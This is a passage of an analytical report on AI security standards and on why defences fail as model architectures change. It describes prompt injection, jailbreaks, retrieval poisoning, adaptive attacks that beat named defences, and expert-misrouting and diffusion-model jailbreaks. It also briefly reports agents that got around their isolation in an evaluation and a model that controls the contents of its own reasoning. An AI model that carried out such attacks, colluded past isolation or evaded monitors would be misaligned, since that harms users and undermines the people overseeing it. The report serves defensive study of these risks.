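CEN and CENELEC chose to speed up the existing procedure. At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, their technical boards told JTC 21 to set up a small group of already-active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which CEN-CENELEC did not name in its announcement. The working groups would receive each draft for information and final comments before the Enquiry. If the Enquiry was positive, the committee could skip the Formal Vote and would then address the comments in the next version of the standard.

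That last provision could save the most time. Handling comments takes about 18 weeks, whereas the Formal Vote itself now takes only four. The drawback is that a national body could point out a faulty requirement during the Enquiry and still see it published, with a correction to follow in a later edition.

The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several of the key people involved opposed the decision. CEN and CENELEC answered that the measures were temporary and that the Enquiry remained open to everyone.

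It is hard to tell how much time the package has saved. CEN and CENELEC may not have used the shortcut for EN 18286, which was already about to enter its Enquiry when the boards met. Its catalogue entry also lists a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. The planned publication date for prEN 18282, 12 January 2027, suggests that they intended to use the shortcut for that standard. A 12-week Enquiry from 7 May 2026 ends on 30 July, and 18 weeks of work on comments and five weeks for ratification then lead to 7 January 2027. That leaves no time for a Formal Vote before the planned date.

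From the first quarter of 2027, all European standards will by default be published directly after a positive Enquiry, according to CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*. This is milder than the shortcut for the AI standards, because the committee must first consider all the comments and must hold a Formal Vote if it agrees on technical changes. Working groups will also be able to start drafting while members are still voting on the project. A standard that needed no changes could then take about 77 weeks instead of 97, but the recommended drafting time would stay at 50 weeks, and drafting is where the AI standards lost most of their time.

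### Speed and secrecy

In July 2025, three months before the exceptional measures, Corporate Europe Observatory complained that private bodies were writing the AI standards behind closed doors, even though the standards would have legal effect. It argued that the Commission had a duty to open up the process, and asked for publication of the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents.

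The Commission's position shifted during the dispute. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the organisation that it was not responsible for the content that CEN and CENELEC produce "or the way in which they produce it". The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked how this fit with a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice relied on the Commission's close supervision of harmonised standards. The Commission then accepted a duty of "detailed monitoring" but maintained that the standards bodies were responsible for the drafting.

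The Commission also defended keeping the drafts secret. It argued that a standard has no legal effect before it is cited, so the public's right to see the law does not yet apply, and that releasing preparatory texts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from selling standards. The two bodies said that their rules restrict working documents to participants, and that for AI they had gone further than usual by providing a public website and a newsletter. That newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

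In April 2026 Anjinho (2026) asked for a meeting to explore whether the Commission had legal instruments to require more transparency. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

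The complaint is older than the exceptional measures, but the measures make it more serious. The Commission said outsiders can influence a standard through the Enquiry, in which any stakeholder can comment on the draft. Under the October 2025 package, those comments may not affect the standard until its second edition. A small drafting group also gives each member more influence over the text, and the public still cannot find out whom the members work for.

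### Codes of practice

A code of practice can avoid most of this procedure. The Commission's AI Office began work on the code for general-purpose models on 30 September 2024 and published it on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote the drafts and nearly 1,000 participants commented on them. The code missed the AI Act's deadline by more than two months, but the process took just over nine months, less than the drafting stage alone of a typical harmonised standard.

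The code was finished faster because it needed no national votes and has a weaker legal effect. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Developers that do sign can use the code to show how they comply, but they don't get the presumption of compliance that a cited standard gives. The code could also contain more general commitments than CENELEC's rules on verifiable requirements would allow.

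CEN and CENELEC want something similar within their own system. In a 2026 follow-up to a discussion with members of the European Parliament, they listed plans that included new types of document for emerging areas where a full European standard may take longer.

### Community lists with numbered editions

OWASP and MITRE maintain public lists of threats and can publish a new edition whenever their contributors have enough material. Besides the AI Exchange, OWASP's volunteers produce a "Top 10" of the main risks for applications built on large language models.

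| Date | Edition | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, by MITRE, Microsoft and others | First version of what became ATLAS |
| June 2021 | MITRE ATLAS | New name and a public website |
| August 2023 | OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications, version 1.0 | Prompt injection in first place; insecure plugins |
| October 2023 | Version 1.1 | Small revisions |
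| November 2024 | 2025 edition | Leaks of system prompts; weaknesses in retrieval |
| October 2025 | ATLAS update | 14 techniques and sub-techniques for attacking agents |
| December 2025 | OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications | Separate list for agents |

OWASP's volunteers listed insecure plugins as a risk five months after OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, far sooner than NIST could produce its overlays for agents. OWASP's lists are much shorter than an overlay, and the volunteers only have to describe risks and suggest remedies, without defining what counts as compliance.

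Frequent editions also cause problems. A contract that requires a supplier to address "the OWASP Top 10" means something different after each revision unless it names the edition. The Top 10 reflects its contributors' judgement of what matters most, so a risk dropped from the list may still be a real danger. ATLAS records techniques that somebody has already used or demonstrated, so it will always be somewhat behind the most inventive attackers.

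A harmonised standard cannot match this speed simply by telling companies to follow the latest list. Under CENELEC's rules, the documents that a standard makes compulsory should normally be dated editions of European, ISO or IEC standards. Committees may use other documents only exceptionally and with a justification. If an undated reference affects compliance with the law, they must also have considered what future changes to the document would mean. These rules protect companies from obligations that volunteers could change overnight, but they also mean that a cited standard can go out of date as the list it drew on is updated.

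### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices. Manufacturers normally need its authorisation before they sell a significantly changed device, which is impractical for software that its makers retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

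In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that finds signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The maker would state in advance which test images it will use and how accurate the retrained program must be. If the program missed that target, the maker could not release it under the plan.

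The FDA examines the method of change more closely at the start instead of reviewing each new version. A plan can cover only changes the manufacturer foresees, and the device must keep its intended use. The AI Act applies a narrower version of this idea to high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment.

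In security, such a plan could let a company replace a model with its next version once it passed an agreed set of attack tests, without waiting for a new standard or assessment. But AI security lacks agreed tests, and fixed tests would become less useful as attackers adapted. A plan would also help little if the system's architecture changed. A company that connected its chatbot to customers' email would need a new assessment, because tests written for the old system would not include messages from strangers.

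## Why does a security measure built for one architecture fail on the next?

Developers' one general method for hardening a model is to attack it, train it on the attacks that worked, and repeat until those attacks stop working. The method began with image classifiers, where researchers could define exactly what counted as an attack. Chatbots, retrieval systems, agents and groups of agents have each removed something the method relied on.

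### Image classifiers

Ordinary training often leaves an image classifier open to evasion attacks. It looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Adversarial training, as formulated in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), looks for weights that keep the loss small even on the worst picture an attacker could substitute:

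minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. The attacker adds a change δ of size ‖δ‖ at most ε. At each training step, an algorithm searches within that limit for the change that raises the loss most. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture.

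Developers who use this method must begin with "a precise definition of the attacks our models should be resistant to", and ε supplies it by limiting how far each colour value in a picture may change. If the limit is eight steps out of 255, the training gives no assurance about changes of twenty steps or about a rotated picture.

Adversarial training also gives no proof, because a better search might find a more harmful change within the same limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for a different method. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier picks the right one on a share p of the noisy copies. Then no change smaller than

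R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and R is a straight-line distance between two pictures treated as long lists of numbers.

The formula comes from the worst case. Moving a picture by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The right label's share falls the most if the boundary between the two classes is flat and perpendicular to the move. It then drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r equals σΦ⁻¹(p), the radius R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. With p = 0.8, R is only 0.42. A developer can increase σ to enlarge the radius, but more noise makes pictures harder to recognise, so p falls.

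A radius of 1.16 is small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could completely change one value in one pixel and stay within it. A sticker covering 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 colour values, and changing each by 0.5 moves the picture a distance of about 43, so the guarantee does not cover stickers on a stop sign. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5.

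Researchers have since extended smoothing to regions of other shapes, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022). The guarantees from smoothing still depend on a mathematical description of the changes they cover.

### Chatbots: no small changes

No choice of ε works well for text. A picture can be halfway between two others, but nothing is halfway between the words "pay" and "refuse". Counting changed words does not help much either. A limit of one changed word would allow someone to remove "not" from "do not transfer the money", which reverses its meaning, but would rule out rephrasing a whole page in a way that keeps its meaning.

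People attacking a chatbot also have no reason to keep their changes small. Someone who alters a stop sign has to keep it close to the original so that drivers don't notice, but a chatbot user can type anything.

Failure is also harder to define for a chatbot than for an image classifier. An image has a correct label, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Developers often use another model to make this judgment, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

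Prompt injection is easy to confuse with a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get something the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and other text in a single input. Serving software joins the system prompt, the user's message and any documents into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Special markers within the sequence show where each part begins. The model calculates the next token from the whole sequence, and it has learned from examples how much weight to give the text after each marker. Training can make it favour the operator's instructions, but no separate mechanism enforces that preference, so text that resembles an operator's instruction may have the same effect as a real one.

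Developers continued to train chatbots on attacks, but often without searching for the worst case, the step that made adversarial training effective on images. They collected known attacks, trained the model to resist them and assumed that it would also resist new ones.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses a list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs attacks against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

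The researchers used several attack methods that followed the same basic loop. A program or person proposes an attack, tests it, then keeps and changes the most promising versions. In one method, a language model suggested the changes, and in another the researchers also trained the attacking model on its results. More than 500 people took part in a separate competition.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
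|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Mark trusted text, or repeat the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Add an optimised warning to the prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers; StruQ | Train the model against attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model against prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Use a separate detector | Above 90% |
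| PIGuard | Use a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Run the model a second time with a hidden task and compare its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
| Data Sentinel | Check whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |

On a fixed test, attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as rarely as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. A buyer who saw only those figures would have greatly overestimated the protection. The successful attacks often presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, or imitated instructions from the system. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which offers little protection when the harmful action is presented as a way to fulfill that request.

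The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues did not test them all in the same way. They also gave attackers ample computing power, which a real criminal may not have, and they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. But an automated search can't certify a defence as safe, because it can miss attacks that people find. On a selected set of cases, their search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time.

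Fixed attacks have become even less informative as models have improved. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of automated jailbreak on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks and blocked almost all of those that only disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the attacks that succeeded adapted to the model's answers.

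A company could therefore meet a pass mark on a fixed list of attacks by training on similar ones. An adaptive test measures more, but its result depends on the attackers' skill and how long they keep trying.

### Retrieval: poisoning after training

When a system uses retrieval, its important data can change after release. The bank's assistant looks up documents every time a customer asks a question, and someone can add or alter those documents at any time. A developer who screens the training data, hardens the model and tests it before release may assume that the important data will then stay the same.

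An attacker who wants to poison training data has to place material where a developer will collect it, wait for training to finish and hope the material has the intended effect. One document may be enough to poison a retrieval system, provided the search program selects it for the right question. The document takes effect as soon as the system indexes it.

Checks on the model do not detect an attacker's change to the bank's list of fees. The model itself is unchanged, so it still matches the cryptographic hash that its developer published.

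A poisoned document may contain no instructions. A filter that searches for commands will miss a false account number, which looks much like a true one. A filter strict enough to stop every unusual document would reject many legitimate ones. Nasr and colleagues found a similar problem with injected instructions. Many were not obviously harmful, and one looked like an ordinary note about company policy.

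Retrieval makes repair easier because an operator who finds a false document can delete it without retraining the model. But the operator must first discover which document caused the bad answer, and must check whether the assistant has copied the false information into other files.

### Agents: bad text becomes bad action

An agent reads text from strangers and has permission to act. A chatbot's user may notice a bad answer, but an agent with email access may send private files before the user sees anything.

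*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed how much a fixed test could understate this danger. The centre tested agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking. Each agent had an ordinary task to complete but came across text containing instructions to do something harmful.

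The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The American testers and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to design new attacks for this model. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had not used in the design. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular company's system.

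CAISI also repeated attacks, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Across five tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so the average success rate is a poor measure of the damage an attacker could do.

#### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

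Suppose a filter stops 99% of injections and an attacker makes 200 independent attempts. The probability that the filter stops all of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 87%. To reduce that to 1%, the filter would have to stop about 99.995% of attempts.

Repeated attempts to attack a model are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and more than 99% within 100. Some situations are much easier to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times in a difficult one is likely to fail again.

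The 87% figure is therefore probably too high for an attacker who keeps making similar attempts, though one who learns from each failure may do better. Sending one email to many people creates a different pattern of risk, because an email that gets past a filter in one inbox will probably get past the same filter in the others.

#### Results from 2026

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but their results vary greatly with the test. In a competition that Gray Swan held in late 2025, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once.

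An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all the scenarios, its final answer gave the user no sign of it, which made success harder. But participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers often do not. Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that have a single turn to work.

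Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios, holding five more rounds between the first quarter of 2026 and August, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). New attacks can change a model's score considerably. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published that September, gives 4.8% for Opus 5 on a version with nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. Some requests now went to an older model, and this change to the test may also explain part of the increase.

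Fable 5.1 did better on that benchmark, with an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts. The rate was 9.2% for the most resistant model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Judged by this test alone, Fable 5.1 seems close to safe against prompt injection.

Adaptive tests in coding gave a very different result. Gray Swan trained its attack program, Shade, against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it on newer models with 200 attempts per scenario. A second version of Shade trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. The last column adds probes, which are detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

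| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 went from one of the lower rates to the highest when only the attacker changed. The probes helped every model, but even with them the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1. Anthropic regards this as a stress test that strongly favours the attacker, who trained on the same scenarios and had many attempts. Real attackers usually know the target system less well, and repeated failures may give them away.

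A model's security depends as much on how people use it as on the attacker. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding setting. When it operated a graphical desktop without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. Opus 5 showed the reverse pattern, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios but a 90.93% success rate for the stronger coding attacker. A company therefore can't assume that a result from one setting holds in another, even for the same model.

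OpenAI's models show a related difference. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when an attack came directly in a chat and higher rates when it came through tools and outside content. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer tasks, but better jailbreak resistance does not show how well an agent resists instructions in someone else's document.

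#### When one safeguard weakens another

Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for dangerous hacking requests to Fable 5.1 and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, the classifier diverted about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on a request that Opus 4.8 answered, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

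A classifier meant to prevent misuse exposed users to more prompt injection because it diverted some requests to an older model. In a browser test, about 16% of attempts switched to an older model, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The diverted requests may also have been easier to attack, so the older model may not explain the whole difference. On Gray Swan's benchmark of known attacks, where the classifier diverted 23% of requests, attacks succeeded almost equally often on both routes.

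Testing each part separately would have missed this, because Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks and the classifier worked as designed. A security team has to test the combination that users receive, and test it again whenever anyone changes how requests are routed.

### Groups of agents

In a system like Anthropic's research assistant, an agent that reads websites may send the agent directing it an ordinary report that contains a hidden instruction. A filter that inspects only incoming web pages will not check that report, because it comes from inside the system.

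Developers who protect a single agent can treat outside text as untrusted and the operator's text as trusted. A message from another agent fits neither category well, because the operator chose the agent that wrote it but its contents may come from a stranger. A strict rule would treat every such message as untrusted, but agents need to act on one another's messages to work together.

An injection can also copy itself. If a successful injection makes an agent forward it to n others, and it succeeds against each with probability q, one compromised agent compromises nq more on average. With a filter that stops 99% of injections, q is 0.01. An agent that writes to ten others will then compromise 0.1 on average, and the attack will usually die out. An agent that writes to 200 others will compromise two on average, and the attack can spread. Real systems are less regular, but the calculation shows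 why a filter that is good enough for a small group of agents may fail in a large one.

Separation between agents can fail without an outside attacker. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation, had found a way to communicate and acted together.

There is much less evidence about groups of agents than about single agents. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed gave each attacker one agent and one injected text. Anthropic says its automated audit of model behaviour, a separate kind of test, covers cases with several agents fairly thinly.

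### New model architectures

The changes from chatbots to groups of agents are in system architecture. A new model architecture can also undermine a security measure, even if the system around the model stays the same.

#### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers or acts. This gives it a chance to recognise a suspicious instruction, but it also creates more text that an attack can influence. Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with and without reasoning against three versions of the Shade attacker, two for coding and one for computer use. Attacks succeeded less often with reasoning in four of the six comparisons. Against the stronger coding attacker, reasoning cut the success rate for Sonnet 5 from 40.30% to 19.47%, but the rate for Opus 5 was higher with reasoning (90.93%) than without it (84.94%).

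The effect of thinking was also difficult to measure. Gray Swan found that some earlier test runs labelled "without thinking" had used it, because a default setting had changed. Anyone who used those runs as a baseline would have compared them with other runs that also used thinking.

Security teams might also read the written reasoning for signs of an attack, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that this text is long and that companies usually do not show users the raw version. It may also be incomplete. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, could control the contents of its reasoning more reliably than most earlier models. The company calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

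#### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture of experts, each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Safety training may affect some experts more than others. *Misrouter* (2026) describes attacks that use only the wording of a request to steer it from experts with strong safety training to experts with weaker safety training. A model without a router has no equivalent weakness.

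*RASET* (2026) gives a somewhat different account of where refusals come from. In its experiments, the choice of experts depended much more on a request's topic than on its harmful intent, so refusal seemed to depend mostly on what happened inside the experts for that topic. Small changes to a few experts could undo the safety training while leaving the router's behavior almost unchanged, so a monitor that checked only the router could miss the tampering. The attack requires access to the weights, so it mainly threatens models that anyone can download.

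The two accounts may describe different parts of the same process, and the answer may depend on the model. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found fewer apparent safety experts in Mixtral, which uses two of eight experts at a time, than in OLMoE, which uses eight of 64. It suggests that Mixtral's fewer, larger experts had to become generalists. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) proposes safety training designed around the router. Such training could not be applied unchanged to a model without a router, and it might even work differently in Mixtral than in OLMoE.

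#### Diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right. If such a model begins its answer with a refusal, the words that follow usually continue it. A diffusion language model starts with blanks across the whole answer and fills them in over several passes, using the text on both sides of each blank. An attacker may therefore be able to set part of the text in advance, so that the model fills in the rest to match and never begins a refusal.

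*Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) found that existing jailbreaks failed on diffusion models, but that an attack adapted to the way these models generate text succeeded 97% of the time. A buyer who had run only the older attacks would have concluded that the new architecture was safer. *The Devil behind the mask* (2025) found that defences designed for left-to-right models failed against attacks adapted to diffusion models.

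Diffusion models may still have some safety advantage. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) describes both a safety benefit of diffusion and a way that benefit fails. In February, it reported no known published work on jailbreaks of commercial diffusion models such as Google's Gemini Diffusion. By October, *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) had presented a way to transfer jailbreaks from left-to-right models to diffusion models. Defenders are adapting too, and *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) proposes a detector that uses a diffusion model's internal state before the model produces text.

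#### Weaknesses that carry over

Some attacks need no adaptation. Dziemian and colleagues found general strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several companies. They suspect that the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. The 13 models tested included both mixtures of experts, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2, and models with the older, undivided design, but no diffusion language model. The results are therefore better evidence that attacks transfer between companies' models than that they transfer between all architectures.

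CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which had beaten the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way around. A company that switches to a cheaper, less resistant model may therefore be exposed immediately to attacks developed against more resistant ones. If it switches to a more resistant model, old attacks may stop working, but that alone does not show how well the new model will withstand attacks designed for it.

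## Can a security measure be written to hold for every architecture?

Some measures already hold across architectures. Since the 1970s, security engineers have advised organisations to give each program only the permissions it needs, and this applies to an agent as well as it did to a mainframe. But if a measure relies on the model to recognise an attack, somebody has to test it again with every new model. Standards writers want wording that is durable and easy to check, but the most durable wording is often the hardest to check.

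### Technology-neutral rules

Lawyers have long debated whether rules can be written to hold as technology changes. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops separated several aims behind the phrase "technology-neutral". Legislators may want to treat the same conduct alike online and offline, to avoid favouring one kind of product, or to write a law they won't have to amend every few years. The last aim matters most for a security standard, but the further a rule moves from actual technology, the less certain people can be about what it requires.

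Chris Reed, a British professor of electronic commerce law, argued in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) that neutrality takes different forms. Some rules apply whatever the technology, while others cover a single technology without favouring any version of it. In GuardAI's *Review of EU and international standards* (2026), researchers selected ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2 from 886 standards for closer study because both apply directly to the robustness of neural networks. These two standards are neutral in the narrower sense. Transformers, mixtures of experts and diffusion models are all neural networks, so changing from one to another does not by itself take a system out of scope, though the tools and documents connected to the network may fall outside it.

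A rule can also look neutral but fit only one technology. The EU's 1999 directive on electronic signatures described "advanced" signatures in general terms, but in practice suppliers met the description with public-key cryptography. People who write AI security standards can make a similar mistake if they treat the image classifier as the normal case.

### Outcome, process or technique

Requirements take three basic forms. An outcome rule sets a result and leaves the method open, as when a city limits the noise from a factory. A technique rule prescribes the method, such as a particular silencer. A process rule requires the organisation to study its own risks, choose measures and keep records.

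*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that outcome rules suit problems where an inspector can measure the result, and technique rules suit organisations similar enough for one method to work in all of them. Process rules are most useful where neither condition holds, as in food safety. AI security looks like another such case, since nobody can reliably measure resistance to attack and the systems differ greatly.

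*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) examines the weaknesses of rules that specify outcomes, which many regulators regard as the best kind. An organisation may reach the measured target without achieving what the regulator wanted. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the test and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer can create a similar gap between test results and actual security without intending to cheat, by training a model on the attacks the assessor will use.

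A weakness of process rules is that a company can document its decisions thoroughly and still make poor ones. Technique rules are the easiest to check, but they usually go out of date first.

### Two provisions in EN 304 223

Provision 5.1.2-2 of ETSI's standard EN 304 223 is almost purely an outcome rule. It requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems "are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". It specifies no model or method, so a new architecture will not make it obsolete.

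However, no test can confirm that a system meets it. If each independent attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 failed attacks, the true success rate could therefore still plausibly be as high as 1%. A tester would need about 30,000 failed attacks to lower that limit to 1 in 10,000. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

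ETSI acknowledges in the standard that AI systems will carry some risk whatever measures an organisation takes, so "withstand" can hardly mean that no attack ever succeeds. An assessor will probably ask for evidence that the developer considered attacks during design and tested against them, which in practice makes this a rule about process rather than outcome. A separate ETSI document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess systems against the standard.

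Provision 5.1.2-6 is more useful to an auditor. It covers any AI system that interacts with other systems or data sources, and allows permissions "only … as required for functionality" and after a risk assessment. The word "agent" does not appear in the standard, but the provision fits agents well because it concerns an AI system's connections to everything else. A chatbot with no tools has few permissions to check, but if the operator later connects it to email, the provision applies to the new permissions without amendment.

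An auditor can list those permissions and compare them with the system's tasks, but "functionality" is open to interpretation. A company that describes its agent as a general office assistant can justify giving it access to nearly everything in the office. As agents become more general, the provision will still apply to them but may restrict them less.

### The grid in prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282, is more detailed. It covers five types of attack: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and attacks on model flaws. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack, which makes 25 combinations. "Control" here means limiting the consequences over time, which is narrower than the American sense. The draft covers threats to generative models in one short clause without these subdivisions.

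The five responses apply to any architecture, since an organisation can try to prevent or detect almost anything, but the descriptions of the attacks are less general. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input". This definition fits an altered stop sign but not a jailbreak. The draft covers attacks on language models separately, under direct and indirect prompt injection, so a developer who looked only under evasion would find a concept made for images.

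A principle near the start allows for differences between systems. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use another measure and justify the choice in the technical documentation. For example, a company with a diffusion language model would not have to install a defence that works only on models that generate text from left to right.

This flexibility also makes the standard harder to apply consistently, because the assessor has to judge an argument instead of checking a fact. Two assessors may disagree about what was attainable, and a provider may always conclude that only the cheaper measure was. How strict the standard is in practice will depend heavily on the draft's clauses about what testers should assume the attacker knows and what counts as passing a test.

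### NIST's overlays: the same requirement with different explanations

NIST is writing security guidance for particular kinds of system. Its five planned overlays adapt SP 800-53, its existing catalogue of measures, to particular use cases. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the catalogue gives a common technical foundation, and organisations can manage risks to AI with methods similar to those they use for other software.

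NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), the outline for predictive AI, shows the method most clearly. It matches each attack in NIST's catalogue to measures in SP 800-53. It assumes that the organisation already has the measures NIST recommends for systems of moderate importance. It then tailors measures to two workflows, one for predicting when equipment will fail and one for screening job applicants.

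An overlay can change a measure's requirement, a parameter such as how often to do something, or the accompanying explanation. The outline works through 11 measures as examples. It changes the explanation in all 11, a parameter in one and the requirement in none. Under the changed parameter, organisations should also scan for vulnerabilities after a significant change to the model.

The 11 examples suggest that general security requirements often still apply when the technology changes, but the advice on how to meet them does not. The examples are weak evidence about chatbots and agents because NIST chose them to illustrate the format, they concern predictive AI, and NIST has asked reviewers to propose measures that SP 800-53 lacks. NIST plans to release the volume on agents last.

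Some of the explanations may need more revision than others as architectures change. NIST's explanation of least privilege, the rule that people and software get only the access they need, already covers "AI agents", so it would need little change for the agent overlay. The explanation for detecting unauthorised commands recommends checking input for system commands, much as programmers check for SQL injection. That can work for sensor readings in a fixed format, but it would work badly for the free text that a language model reads, and it may already be unreliable for job applications.

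### RAND's security levels: describing the attacker

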